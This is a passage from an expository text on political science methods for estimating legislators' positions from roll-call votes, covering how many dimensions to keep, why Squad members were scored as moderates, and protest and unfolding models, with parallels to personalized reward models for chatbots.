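D is a linear function of the legislator's position, so the probability is too. This lets the analyst use factor analysis, a fast technique that extracts dimensions from the correlations between legislators' votes. Each dimension's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the votes that dimension accounts for, and the analyst keeps the dimensions whose eigenvalues are large enough to be significant. *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (Leibon, Pauls and colleagues, 2011) puts the usual number at five or more. Snyder and Tim Groseclose, who used the technique to measure party pressure,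 kept about six on average.

The formula can give impossible probabilities for people far from the cutpoint. Suppose m is 4 for the earlier bill, which has a cutpoint of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. For a person at 2, D is 3 and the chance of a "yes" is 87.5%. For a person at 3, D is 5 and the chance is 112.5%. In *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach*, an appendix to their paper on party discipline, Poole, Rosenthal and Nolan McCarty tested the method on artificial votes from a one-dimensional House. Between 16% and 24% of the estimated probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

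A linear formula can also produce dimensions that do not exist. Suppose four legislators stand on a line, and three bills have their cutpoints in the three gaps between neighbors. From left to right, the votes on the three bills are no-yes-yes-yes, no-no-yes-yes and no-no-no-yes. One dimension explains all twelve votes. But a straight line can't jump from 0 (no) to 1 (yes) and then stay there, so a linear model needs three dimensions to reproduce the votes exactly. This effect is weaker in real data because of noise, but it could account for some of Heckman and Snyder's additional dimensions.

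Leibon and colleagues think both sides are partly right. They group legislators who vote alike, subtract each group's typical voting pattern, and look for new groups in what remains, repeating this until the remainder looks random. In the Senate of 2003–04, the first round produced a single line that separated the parties, and the second produced a different division based on issues. Their model classified votes more accurately than either NOMINATE or a six-dimensional version of Heckman and Snyder's model. If they are right, the two sides disagree largely about how big a dimension has to be before it counts.

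### How the criteria treat a small group

Suppose 100 senators vote on 500 bills, and five of the senators hold an unusual view on an issue that comes up in 50 of the bills. On those 50 bills, a one-dimensional model predicts the five senators' votes correctly only 10% of the time, and adding a second dimension raises this to 90%. Accuracy for each of the five rises by 80 percentage points on a tenth of their votes, or 8 points overall. Accuracy for the other 95 senators doesn't change, so the Senate average rises by 5% of 8 points, or 0.4 points.

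An analyst who relies on classification would drop this dimension, since Poole and Rosenthal dropped one that added 1.0 point. Using APRE wouldn't help, because it also pools everyone's votes. If the average vote splits two to one, APRE rises by only 0.012.

Eigenvalue rules compare the variance a dimension explains with that of a single senator or with noise. Each senator contributes one unit of variance to the correlation matrix, so the Kaiser rule keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1. This keeps too many dimensions. If all 100 senators voted by coin toss, about 45 eigenvalues would exceed 1. Parallel analysis instead compares the eigenvalues with those from a random vote matrix of the same size, where the largest would be about 2.1. If the five senators always broke with their parties together on the 50 bills, and all other votes followed party lines, the first two eigenvalues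 would be about 98.3 and 1.7. The second would pass the Kaiser rule but fail parallel analysis. An elbow test, which keeps the dimensions before the point where the plotted eigenvalues level off, would also keep only the first.

Likelihood tests measure how much more probable the observed votes become when the model has another dimension. The test statistic is twice the rise in the logarithm of that probability. The five senators' 250 votes on the issue raise it by about 880. The second dimension also adds about 600 parameters, one for each senator and one for each bill, and these raise the statistic by roughly another 600 by fitting noise, for a total of about 1,480. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) applies a penalty of 2 for each new parameter, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) applies a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of votes, here 10.8.

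| Criterion | Result for the second dimension | Needed to keep it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser rule | 1.7 | more than 1 | keep |
| Parallel analysis | 1.7 | more than about 2 | drop |
| Likelihood ratio test at the 5% level | about 1,480 | 658 | keep |
| AIC | about 1,480 | 1,200 | keep |
| BIC | about 1,480 | 6,490 | drop |

Aldrich and colleagues call the penalties in AIC and BIC arbitrary, and regard the number of dimensions as a matter of the researcher's judgment. They add that roll-call researchers rarely run formal tests, which are often impractical for models of this size. Fit alone can't determine the number, because a model with enough dimensions reproduces every vote.

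In held-out prediction, the analyst hides some votes, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden ones. A dimension that fits only noise doesn't improve these predictions. But the test can also reject a dimension that helps predict the five senators' votes. A second dimension gives each of the other 95 a coordinate that the analyst must estimate, and errors in those coordinates make their predictions a little worse. If the 95 lose more than 0.42 points each, average accuracy falls even though the five gain 8 points each.

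### Votes that never enter the count

Poole and Rosenthal excluded votes with fewer than 2.5% of voters on the losing side. In a full House of 435, this removes every vote with ten or fewer dissenters, so if the same ten members were the only dissenters on a hundred bills, all hundred votes would be excluded. Heckman and Snyder excluded only votes with less than 1% on the losing side, which means four or fewer dissenters. Their lower cutoff gives small groups a better chance of appearing as a dimension, though it's unclear how much of the disagreement this explains.

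Other conflicts never reach a recorded vote. Committees can hold bills back, and party leaders have reason to avoid floor votes on bills that would split their own party. Aldrich and colleagues cite Jeffery Jenkins's finding that the stable low-dimensional pattern of voting disappeared in the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties.

Poole and Rosenthal checked whether a narrow agenda could explain their results. They sorted House votes from 99 Congresses by subject and found no significant relation between the variety of subjects and the gain from a second dimension. But their measure of variety changed little from one Congress to the next, and it covered only the votes that leaders had allowed.

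The number of dimensions observed also depends on how votes are pooled. In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl analyzed votes from 1955 to 2008 bill by bill. They found that voting patterns on individual bills were usually complex, and that combining bills reduced the number of dimensions they observed. Poole and Rosenthal's subject groups, which held between 229 and 714 votes each, may have been too broad to show these patterns. But a single bill has few votes, so it is easier to mistake noise for a dimension.

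### How two parties can hide many dimensions

Aldrich and colleagues simulated legislatures with a known number of dimensions. Each legislature had 101 members, who held positions on 1 to 20 issues and voted on 525 randomly placed bills. It had no party leaders and no agenda control. Within each party, positions on an issue had a standard deviation of 1. The party averages differed by a distance D on one to four issues and were the same on the rest.

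With D at 0, the votes appeared low-dimensional only when there were few issues. With D at 3, even a simulated legislature with 15 issues produced fit statistics in the range of the actual Senate from 1945 to 2010. A separation of 3 isn't extreme, since the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarized since the war, resembled a simulation with D at 3 or 4.

This happens because the parties' separation on several issues adds up along one line. If the parties are 3 apart on each of four issues, the variance is 10 along the line between the party averages and 1 in any direction at right angles to it. One dimension then captures the largest division, and each remaining dimension adds little, even though legislators still disagree about the other issues. The benchmark that Poole and Rosenthal used against Koford doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that legislators are spread evenly instead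 of gathered into two parties.

Analyzing each party separately removes most of the problem. In the simulations, the fit within a party hardly changed as the parties moved apart. When Aldrich and colleagues analyzed the parties separately in the actual Senate, the apparent decline in the number of dimensions disappeared, and recent Senates may have had slightly more. They think the record looks more like a multidimensional conflict between increasingly separate parties than one that has shrunk to a single dimension.

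This evidence depends on what divides members of the same party. If party explained all the regular voting and the rest were random, a within-party analysis would also seem to need many dimensions. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that the rest is random, because members keep fairly stable positions within their parties over time. Their analysis also assumes that bills that split a party reach the floor at random, which is less likely if leaders try to prevent such votes. One dimension can still predict votes in Congress well, but that accuracy is weak evidence that legislators care about only one thing.

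### What the agenda adds

Clinton and Meirowitz (2001), in *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model*, find another reason analysts may count too few dimensions. Standard models estimate a separate "no" position for every bill, even though a failed bill leaves policy where the last successful bill put it. In 1790, for example, Congress debated whether to pay 3%, 4% or 6% interest on Revolutionary War debts. If the rate starts at 6%, a later vote for 4% is a vote to raise the rate when Congress has already approved 3%, but a vote to lower it when the 3% proposal has failed.

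Their example has three legislators, here called Dana, Eli and Fay, who vote on three bills in order:

| | Bill A | Bill B | Bill C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | yes | yes |
| Eli | yes | no | yes |
| Fay | no | no | yes |

If the analyst can put the "no" positions anywhere, one dimension is enough. Dana, Eli and Fay stand in that order along it. The cutpoint for A is between Eli and Fay, the cutpoint for B is between Dana and Eli, and the cutpoint for C is beyond Fay.

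The agenda rules this out. A passed, so B and C were each put to a vote against A. Only Dana preferred B to A, and only Fay preferred the original policy to A. On a line, this is possible only if A lies between Dana and Fay. Any move away from A would then make either Dana or Fay worse off, yet all three voted for C. Explaining the votes therefore requires a second dimension.

Clinton and Meirowitz prove a more general version for analysts who choose the number of dimensions with likelihood ratio tests. If analysts are sufficiently worried about keeping too few dimensions, they never keep more when they ignore the agenda than when they include it, and they sometimes keep fewer. The proof covers only analysts this cautious, who require a nearly perfect fit, though Clinton and Meirowitz would have liked to prove the result for every level of caution.

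Clinton and Meirowitz also applied the agenda constraint to the first House (1789–91), though only in one dimension. Members' positions changed little, correlating at 0.97 with the unconstrained estimates, but the bills' cutpoints correlated at only 0.25. For 26 of the 51 successful proposals, the uncertainty range around the proposal's estimated position covered every member's estimated position. They take this as weak evidence that the House needed another dimension or that members were trading votes.

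### Letting the method choose

Some newer methods estimate the number of dimensions together with the model's other parameters. In *Sparse Bayesian Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (2023), the analyst sets only an upper limit on that number, and a prior favors solutions in which each question depends on few dimensions. *An efficient adaptive dimension selection algorithm for multidimensional probit graded response models* (2026) reports 25 runs of such a method on a personality questionnaire. Most runs selected five dimensions, which matched the five broad traits that psychologists expected. Congress is a harder test because nobody knows the correct number of dimensions in advance.

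Recent studies of legislatures differ on how many dimensions to keep. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) compares models of South Korea's National Assembly with one to six dimensions. The model with one dimension had the best BIC. WAIC, which estimates how well a Bayesian model would predict new data, was best with six, but it improved by 2,802 with the second dimension and by only 193 to 279 with each later one. The researchers chose two, partly because they could draw and interpret the result. For the US Congress, *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025) uses a different kind of model and reports that at least three dimensions are needed to capture the essential features of the votes.

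Even a clear second dimension can be hard to interpret. In *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found one in the 2023–24 House that separates party establishments from outsiders at both ends of the political spectrum. In some models, a dimension like this may only reflect protest votes.

### Choosing the size of a learned value space

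A developer of a personalized reward model makes the same choice when deciding how many numbers a user vector should have, or how many prototypes (typical preference positions learned from all users) the model should mix. Machine learning developers ordinarily choose such settings by average accuracy on held-out data. If they do so here, the arithmetic for the five senators also applies to users. Another dimension could give 5 percent of users 8 more points of accuracy while raising the average by 0.4.

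A gain that small is easy to miss. If 100 users each give 50 held-out answers, 0.4 points is 20 answers out of 5,000. With accuracy near 90%, chance alone typically moves the number of correct predictions by about 21. Testing more users would make the gain detectable, but a developer who wants a smaller model might still reasonably decide that 0.4 points doesn't justify a larger one. The developer would see the 8 points only by comparing the two models user by user, or within groups of similar users.

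Adding a dimension to a roll-call model of Congress requires another number for every bill, whereas a reward model needs only one more feature from the shared network and one more number for each user. The user's number is hard to estimate, though, because it must come from a few answers, most of which may have nothing to do with the new dimension.

Some systems fix the number of dimensions in advance. On the social network X, users rate notes that add context to posts, and the Community Notes system favors notes that people with opposing views both rate as helpful. It represents those views with a single dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) applies the argument of Aldrich and colleagues to this design. One dimension can fit the ratings well even if users disagree about several separate things, and the system's own output can't show whether they do.

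## The "Squad": why the most liberal members were scored as moderates

One dimension can fit most votes in Congress and still misplace particular members. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez entered the House in January 2019 supporting the Green New Deal, reparations for slavery and the abolition of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, but NOMINATE ranked her only the 29th most liberal of the new House Democrats. The political scientist Jeffrey Lewis explained her ranking that year on Voteview, the website that publishes NOMINATE scores. A month later he wrote a second analysis, because NOMINATE had also scored Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, the other members of the group known as the Squad, as moderates.

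### A few lone votes

On roll call 48, a spending bill, Ocasio-Cortez was the only Democrat to vote no, and only ten Republicans voted yes. NOMINATE gave her vote less than a 2% chance, even though it had placed her among the moderates. Anyone who follows Congress would recognize the vote as a protest from the left, but NOMINATE cannot represent such a protest, so it counts the vote as evidence that she is conservative.

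When many liberals join the Republicans against a bill, the model estimates a low discrimination for that roll call, so the vote has little effect on anyone's position. But when only one liberal defects, her vote hardly changes the estimates for the bill, and the model can fit it only by moving her toward the center. Lewis points out that this is also how NOMINATE correctly identifies Susan Collins as a moderate Republican.

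A vote with the party moves a member back by much less. Suppose every bill has a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of 6, and a typical Democrat stands at −1. A member at −1 votes with the party 99.8% of the time, and a member at −0.5 does so 95% of the time. A loyal vote is 1.05 times as likely from −1 as from −0.5, while a defection is 19 times as likely from −0.5 as from −1, so it takes about 64 loyal votes to cancel one defection.

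| Votes with the party | Votes against it | Best estimate of position |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | none (further left always fits better) |
| 149 | 1 | −0.83 |
| 145 | 5 | −0.56 |
| 295 | 5 | −0.68 |

Five defections move this member almost halfway to the center, and another 150 loyal votes reverse only about a quarter of that shift. Getting back to −1 would take about 2,000 loyal votes. Lewis found the same asymmetry in Ocasio-Cortez's record, where the fit worsened much faster as he moved her estimated position to the right than as he moved it to the left.

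In his second analysis, *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, Lewis singles out roll call 413, on emergency funding for the southern border. The four were the only Democrats to vote no, joining all but three Republicans. A month earlier, Omar and Tlaib had ranked among the three most liberal new Democrats. Voteview updates its tables as scores change, and they now rank Omar 33rd and Tlaib 34th, with Ocasio-Cortez still 29th. The House held more than 900 roll calls over the whole Congress, but the tables list only 29 votes by Ocasio-Cortez to which NOMINATE gave less than a 40% chance.

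Lewis expected the four members' scores to move back to the left as the House held more votes that divided progressives from moderates, but they didn't. After the Congress ended, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery reported that DW-NOMINATE, the version that puts different Congresses on one scale, still placed Ocasio-Cortez among the most conservative Democrats, at the 90th percentile.

### Little information at the edge

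A person who always answers on the same side has no finite best estimate of their position without a prior, like the legislator who voted yes on all three bills. One example is a person who gives the leftmost answer to three questions with cutpoints at −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 2.

This person's most probable position is −1.11 with a standard normal prior and −1.74 with a normal prior whose standard deviation is 2. The answers are identical in both cases. They show only that the person is on the left, and the prior determines how far left.

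More questions help only if their cutpoints are in the right place. Under the standard normal prior, another answer on the left to a question with a cutpoint at 0 moves the estimate only from −1.11 to −1.18. A question with a cutpoint at −2 is far more useful, because the estimate becomes −1.72 if the person again answers on the left and −1.01 if not.

The House held few votes of this kind, perhaps partly because party leaders have reason to avoid them. Lewis notes that on the great majority of roll calls, NOMINATE predicted the same vote from members at Ocasio-Cortez's moderate position and Omar's liberal one. So there was little evidence to place these members at the liberal end, and a few protest votes were enough to shift their scores toward the center.

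### When both options are far away

The size of the error also depends on the model's utility function. Quadratic utility and NOMINATE's bell curve differ most for members far from both options.

Suppose a moderate Democratic bill lies at −0.5 and the status quo at 0.5. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 2, and its height is set to match the quadratic near a person's ideal point.

| Member's position | Chance of "yes", quadratic utility | Chance of "yes", bell-shaped utility |
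|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 85% |
| −2 | 98% | 92% |
| −4 | 99.97% | 75% |
| −6 | over 99.99% | 54% |

The probability that a member at −4 votes no is 1 in 3,000 under quadratic utility and 1 in 4 under the bell curve. A no vote therefore pulls the member's estimated position toward the center much more strongly in a quadratic model.

The evidence also favors the bell curve outside Congress. Carroll and colleagues found nearly bell-shaped utility in the European Parliament, the French Fourth Republic and California's legislature. They also found it on the US Supreme Court with 4,333 decisions, but could not distinguish the two shapes with nine justices and 213 votes, so a small data set may not settle the question.

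Carroll and colleagues also let the width of the curve vary from person to person, and found that extreme legislators generally have narrower curves than centrists. A person with a narrow curve distinguishes sharply between nearby options but becomes indifferent sooner as both options get farther away. They connect this to older experiments in social psychology, in which people with extreme views rejected a wider range of positions than moderates did.

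The bell curve still can't fully describe the Squad. It allows a distant member to become almost indifferent, but the chance of supporting the nearer option never falls below one half. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2021, *Online Appendix*) argue that this doesn't match how members explained their votes. Neither Omar nor the Republicans were indifferent to the border bill, and they wanted opposite changes. Republicans complained that it restricted the Department of Homeland Security too much, while Omar objected that it gave more money to organizations that were abusing human rights.

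### Letting support peak

To fix this, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use the generalized graded unfolding model, which James Roberts and two colleagues proposed for surveys in 2000. The model splits each observed answer into two hidden ones. A member can vote no from the left because the bill is too conservative, or from the right because it is too liberal. A yes vote can also come from either side.

The analyst gives each hidden answer a weight that depends on d, the member's position minus the position where support for the bill peaks. For a bill with a discrimination of 1 and a threshold of −1, the weights are:

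| Hidden answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| "No" from the left | 1 |
| "Yes" from the left | e^(d + 1) |
| "Yes" from the right | e^(2d + 1) |
| "No" from the right | e^(3d) |

The chance of a "yes" is the sum of the two "yes" weights divided by the sum of all four. It is 73% at the peak, 57% one unit away on either side, 29% two units away and 12% three units away. The threshold sets the width of the region of support. The model has only one more number per bill than the standard model. If a bill's peak lies beyond every member, the curve rises or falls across the whole chamber.

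Estimation is harder because a single "no" is now evidence for two distant positions. The likelihood for one person can have a peak on the far left and another on the far right, with a deep valley between them. An ordinary simulation may find one peak and never reach the other. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery therefore run several simulations in parallel. The "hot" ones cross the valleys because they accept unlikely moves more readily, and they periodically swap positions with a "cold" one. The researchers keep only the cold simulation's draws.

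Mirror-image solutions are also harder to rule out in this model, because fixing one senator's sign during the run doesn't reliably prevent flips. For the 1971–72 Senate, the researchers ran the simulation first and then required Edward Kennedy to be on the left.

A more flexible model could do worse when the simpler one is correct. To check, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery used the standard model to simulate 100 people's answers to 400 questions, then fitted both models to those answers. The two sets of estimated positions correlated at 0.999. So the unfolding model loses little accuracy when no question draws objections from both sides, although it takes longer to run.

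An early draft by Duck-Mayr and Montgomery gives a clear example of two-sided objection from the Supreme Court, a 2014 case about how much restitution one offender owed a victim whom many people had harmed. The majority held that he should pay a share. Justice Sotomayor dissented because she thought he should pay all of it, while Chief Justice Roberts and two conservative colleagues dissented because they thought he should pay nothing. A case like this gives a monotone model almost no information about ideology, because the dissenters come from both ends of the spectrum.

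Of 203 non-unanimous cases from 2010 to 2016, 45 had more than one dissent. The unfolding model fitted the full set slightly better than two monotone models. But it correctly predicted 81% of the votes withheld from fitting, the same share as the standard model for the Court. Its advantage on the Court is in explaining unusual coalitions after the votes are known.

The difference was larger in the House. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery fitted the models to votes by 438 members on 846 roll calls from the 2019–20 Congress. Clinton and colleagues' model scored the Squad as moderates, while the unfolding model placed them as the most liberal members. The next three largest differences were for Pramila Jayapal, Peter DeFazio and Ro Khanna, all members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, whom the unfolding model also moved far to the left. Among Republicans, the main outliers were Thomas Massie and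 Chip Roy, conservatives who often vote against their party's bills because they consider the bills too moderate.

About 17% of the roll calls had a response curve that rose and then fell within the range of members' positions. In both chambers between 2007 and 2020, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three. Yet the standard and unfolding models both classified 96% of House votes correctly. An analyst comparing only average accuracy would have seen no reason to abandon the standard model, even though it placed the most liberal House members near the chamber's center.

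### A protest rate for each member

Lewis returned to the problem with Anthony Fowler. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, keep the standard one-dimensional model and add one number for each member of the majority party, the probability of a protest. It applies only when at least 90% of the majority party votes yes. In that situation, a member protests with probability ρ and otherwise votes as the standard model predicts:

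P(yes) = (1 − ρ) × P(yes in the standard model)

P(no) = ρ + (1 − ρ) × P(no in the standard model)

The model can then distinguish a protest from a moderate's ordinary opposition. Suppose two members each have a protest rate of 5%, and both vote no on a bill. The standard model gives the first, who is far to the left, a 99.5% chance of supporting the bill, and the second, a moderate, a 60% chance. The probability that the vote was a protest is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005), or about 91%, for the first member and 12% for the second.

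The analyst uses these probabilities as weights when re-estimating the members' positions, so the first member's vote counts for 9% of a normal vote and the second member's for 88%. The new positions change the probabilities of protest, so the analyst repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

In the 2021–22 House, the standard model ranked the Squad's six members between 56th and 187th most liberal. With the protest rate added, they were six of the seven most liberal. The seventh was Jesús "Chuy" García. Most other members hardly moved. Jared Golden, the only Democrat to vote against expanding background checks for gun buyers, was the most moderate Democrat under both models because that vote was unsurprising given his others.

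Protests are rare. Fowler and Lewis fitted their model to every Congress from the late 1880s to 2022 and found that the conditions for a protest held on 27.4% of bills, with an average of three protests on each of those. Protests therefore made up fewer than 1 in 500 votes overall. The estimated number of protests changed the outcome only twice, which suggests that members mostly protest when it is safe.

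In most Congresses, removing these votes barely changes the majority party's scores. The largest change came in 1903–04, when Joseph Cannon became Speaker and took unusual powers. Edward Vreeland, a New York Republican, moved from the 95th most conservative member to the 2nd. Vreeland later became an ally of Cannon's, so it's not clear that he was protesting.

The 90% rule is arbitrary, as Fowler and Lewis acknowledge. They report no substantial differences with any threshold between 70% and 95%. Allowing the minority party to protest as well left the 2021–22 rankings almost unchanged.

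### What the two repairs disagree about

Both models move the Squad to the far left, but they explain its votes differently. In the unfolding model, a member's chance of voting no depends only on their position and the bill, so two members at the same position should protest equally often. Fowler and Lewis object that Ocasio-Cortez and Barbara Lee both have very liberal records, but only Ocasio-Cortez has cast many protest votes. Their model can represent this difference because it gives each member a separate rate of protest voting.

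Fowler and Lewis's model has the opposite weakness. It gives each member the same protest rate on every eligible bill, however far the bill falls short of what they want, so it can't represent a member who accepts most compromises but rejects every defense budget. Fowler and Lewis also call protests non-ideological, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons members gave. Tlaib said she opposed the 2019 defense bill because it provided too much money and allowed new nuclear warheads. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery treat such votes as expressions of the same ideology as a member's other votes.

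Neither side can use the Squad's reputation as proof, because both teams knew where the Squad ought to go before they fitted their models. Kalandrakis's warning about estimates that look reasonable applies here. Campaign finance scores, which estimate politicians' positions from who gives them money, provide better evidence. Fowler and Lewis's scores matched the campaign finance scores more closely than the standard model's did in 20 of the 21 Congresses they could check, including many before the Squad existed.

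On the same test, the unfolding model beat the standard model in 7 of 10 Congresses and lost to Fowler and Lewis's model in 7 of 10. This gives the protest rate a modest advantage, but ten Congresses are too few to settle which approach is better. The unfolding approach is also still developing. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) derives another version from a model of how legislators choose, and reports that it performs substantially better than earlier unfolding models on House and Supreme Court votes.

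Which model locates people better depends on why they object. If people reject whatever is too far from their own position, their rejections help the unfolding model locate them. If some people object more often than others with the same views, the unfolding model can wrongly place them at an extreme. The protest model avoids this error by giving little weight to the suspect votes, so those votes add little information about where people stand.

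### Is it only a second dimension?

A skeptic could argue that one dimension is too few, and that the Squad and the Republicans agree on something else, such as distrust of party leaders. A two-dimensional model could then place the Squad on the far left of the first dimension and near the Republicans on the second.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery tried adding a second dimension. Two-dimensional versions of Clinton and colleagues' model and of DW-NOMINATE still placed the Squad among the moderate Democrats on the first dimension. W-NOMINATE, the version that scales one Congress at a time, put them on the far left in 2019–20. But it also placed nearly every Republican and most Democrats on the outer edge of the map, which allowed it to group the Squad with the Republicans on the second dimension. When the researchers applied it to the previous Congress, it placed several of the most uncompromising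 conservatives, including Massie, among the moderates.

They also tested whether the reverse happens, where the unfolding model treats an ordinary second dimension as two-sided opposition. In simulated two-dimensional voting without any such opposition, its estimates correlated at about 0.99 with the true first dimension. In the 1972 Senate, where voting did have a second dimension, it classified 83% of votes correctly, the same as one-dimensional NOMINATE and worse than the two-dimensional version's 87%.

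These tests don't cover every kind of second dimension. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery concede that their model could go wrong if party loyalty declines toward the extremes, because loyalty would then be a second dimension tied to position on the first. In their early draft, they also allow that if members oppose a bill over different specific issues, such as a border wall and detention beds, those issues could count as separate dimensions. But they reject the idea that the Squad and the Republicans share a lasting policy goal.

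Fowler and Lewis accept more of the objection. They say their model can be viewed as two-dimensional, with a second dimension that can only capture protests. But when they added dimensions to a general model, its first-dimension scores did not approach those from their own model, and no weighted combination of its dimensions reproduced them. An analyst who suspects protests therefore has to build them into the model explicitly.

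### When a user objects that a response doesn't go far enough

Users with opposite preferences can also reject the same answer. Suppose a chatbot usually gives 200-word answers about health, and a user who wants 1,000 words gives a 400-word answer a thumbs-down. A reward model that treats each user as either liking or disliking length will count this as evidence that the user wants shorter answers. If the user then rejects a 100-word answer, the evidence conflicts and the estimated preference moves toward zero, so a user with a strong preference about length is scored as nearly indifferent to it.

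The format of the feedback determines whether a developer can detect this. Suppose this user and one who wants only 100 words both see responses that are too far from the length they want, with every other quality held equal.

| Feedback | Wants 100 words | Wants 1,000 words | Shows direction? | Shows dissatisfaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs on a 400-word response | down | down | no | yes |
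| Choice between 300 and 500 words | 300 | 500 | yes | no |
| "Both bad" for the same pair | both bad | both bad | no | yes |
| "Both bad", then the less bad one | both bad, 300 | both bad, 500 | yes | yes |
| Stated reason | "too long" | "too short" | yes | yes |

Many personalized reward models use pairwise comparisons, which have the advantage of revealing the direction of a user's preference. The user only has to decide which response is nearer, as a legislator does with a bill and the status quo. This works only if the user chooses the nearer response, which a legislator voting in protest does not do.

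But a choice between two responses doesn't show how far the user is from both. If no response exceeds 500 words, a user who wants 600 words and a user who wants 1,000 will both pick the longer response every time. They are like the person who gave three leftmost answers, and the prior or a similar penalty in training will determine their estimated positions. To tell them apart, the developer needs a pair such as 600 words against 1,000. If utility is bell-shaped, choices are also unreliable when the two responses are close together and far from what the user wants, because the user will be almost indifferent and may choose at random.

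A "both bad" button supplies some of the missing information about how far a user is from the responses. Developers lose that information if they discard those answers or record them as ties, and a user who finds every response bad then looks the same as one who finds them all equally good. The button usually doesn't show in which direction the user's preference lies, but a user who rejects both a 50-word response and a 2,000-word one probably wants something in between.

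Stated reasons are the most direct evidence, and Duck-Mayr and Montgomery relied on them to interpret the Squad's votes. But a user's explanation covers only what the user thinks to mention. "Too short" may mean that the response needed more detail on one point, in which case a model that only adds words will fail again.

Developers can't copy Fowler and Lewis's 90% rule, because users have no party whose near-unanimous vote would show that an objection is unusual. But after a thumbs-down, the system could offer a shorter and a longer version of the same response and record which one the user picks.

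## Maverick legislators: people whom no single position describes

The Squad's misleading votes were nearly all of one kind, so a model of protest could account for them. Other legislators break with their party in several directions. Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican from Texas, consistently opposed American military involvement abroad. Baron Hill, a Democrat from Indiana, supported gun rights and was wary of government-run health care. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, fitted the standard one-dimensional model to the House of 2009–10. It classified 98% of all votes correctly, but only 83% of Hill's and 80–84% of Paul's.

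Such errors can be explained in two ways. A maverick may have one position and follow it loosely, in which case the surprising votes are noise. Or a maverick may have different positions on different subjects and follow each closely.

### A reliability score for each legislator

The standard model assumes that everyone's votes are equally noisy. Lauderdale (2010), in *Unpredictable Voters in Ideal Point Estimation*, drops this assumption, because local interests and personal quirks make some legislators less predictable than others. His model gives each legislator an error variance as well as a position. With normal noise, the chance of a "yes" becomes

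P(yes) = Φ(b(x − a)/s)

Here Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution (the probit link), and s is the size of the legislator's typical error, with 1 as the usual size. A large s acts like lower discrimination on every bill, but only for that legislator. The votes determine only the relative sizes of legislators' errors, because doubling every s and every b leaves every probability unchanged.

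Suppose every bill has a discrimination of 2 and a cutpoint of 0. A person at 1 with the usual error votes yes 98% of the time. With four times the usual error, the same person votes yes only 69% of the time. A model that assumes everyone has the same error would attribute this lower rate to position alone and place the person at 0.25, so an unpredictable conservative would look like a moderate.

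If all the cutpoints really were at 0, Lauderdale's model couldn't correct this mistake, because the votes would reveal only the ratio of x to s. Bills with other cutpoints separate the two explanations:

| Cutpoint of the bill | "Yes" from a person at 1 with four times the usual error | "Yes" from a person at 0.25 with the usual error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 99% |
| 0 | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
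| 2 | 31% | under 0.1% |

A moderate switches abruptly from support to opposition near the center, whereas an unpredictable person's support declines slowly across the whole range. With equal numbers of bills at −1, 0 and 1, the equal-errors model would place the unpredictable person at about 0.43, still less than halfway to the true position.

In simulations, where the true positions are known, Lauderdale found that his model recovered legislators' relative positions better than models that assume equal error for every legislator. Unpredictable legislators are still hard to locate, though. When a bill's cutpoint is at a legislator's position, a vote with four times the usual error carries one sixteenth as much information about that position.

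### What makes a vote surprising

Bafumi and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler way to handle surprising votes, which keeps the chance of any vote away from 0 and 1:

P(yes) = u + (1 − u − v) × P(yes in the standard model)

The numbers u and v are the chances of an unexpected "yes" and an unexpected "no". The analyst estimates them from the votes, with a prior that allows each to be from 0 to 10%. Suppose the standard model gives a "yes" a 99.995% chance. A "no" then has a chance of about 1 in 20,000, so it shifts the person's estimated position a long way, as Ocasio-Cortez's lone votes did. If u and v are both 5%, the chance of a "no" is about 1 in 20, and the vote shifts the estimate little.

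This protects everyone's estimate against an occasional odd vote. But u and v are the same for everyone, so they can't represent a person who is much less predictable than the rest.

Bafumi and colleagues looked for such people by comparing the number of errors the standard model made in predicting each Supreme Court justice's votes with the number expected. A vote with a 70% predicted chance, for example, should go the other way 30% of the time. Hugo Black's error rate was more than 50% higher than expected, and William Douglas's was more than a third higher. Black's rate was probably high because his views shifted considerably over his career, as other research had found. Douglas's was probably high because he was so far left that no colleague further left could help the model estimate his position.

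A high error variance can therefore have several causes. Lauderdale proposes using it to detect dimensions that the model lacks and positions that change over time. In both cases, the person's votes follow a pattern that the model doesn't capture.

### Two people with the same record

Gwen is the person in the example above, at 1 with four times the usual error. Hal has the usual error but two positions. He is at 1 on domestic bills, which make up 70% of the agenda, and at −1 on foreign policy bills. With every cutpoint at 0, Hal votes yes on 98% of domestic bills and 2% of foreign policy bills, or 69% of all bills, the same share as Gwen. The table shows how many of their votes each type of model would predict correctly.

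| What the model estimates for each person | Gwen | Hal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 69% | 69% | Mistaking inconsistency for moderation |
| One position and an error variance | 69% | 69% | Mistaking several preferences for noise |
| A position for each subject | 69% | 98% | Mistaking noise for several preferences |

An error variance corrects the model's confidence but doesn't show which way Hal will vote. The analyst can predict that by estimating a separate position for Hal on each subject, if the bills have been sorted by subject and there are enough votes on each.

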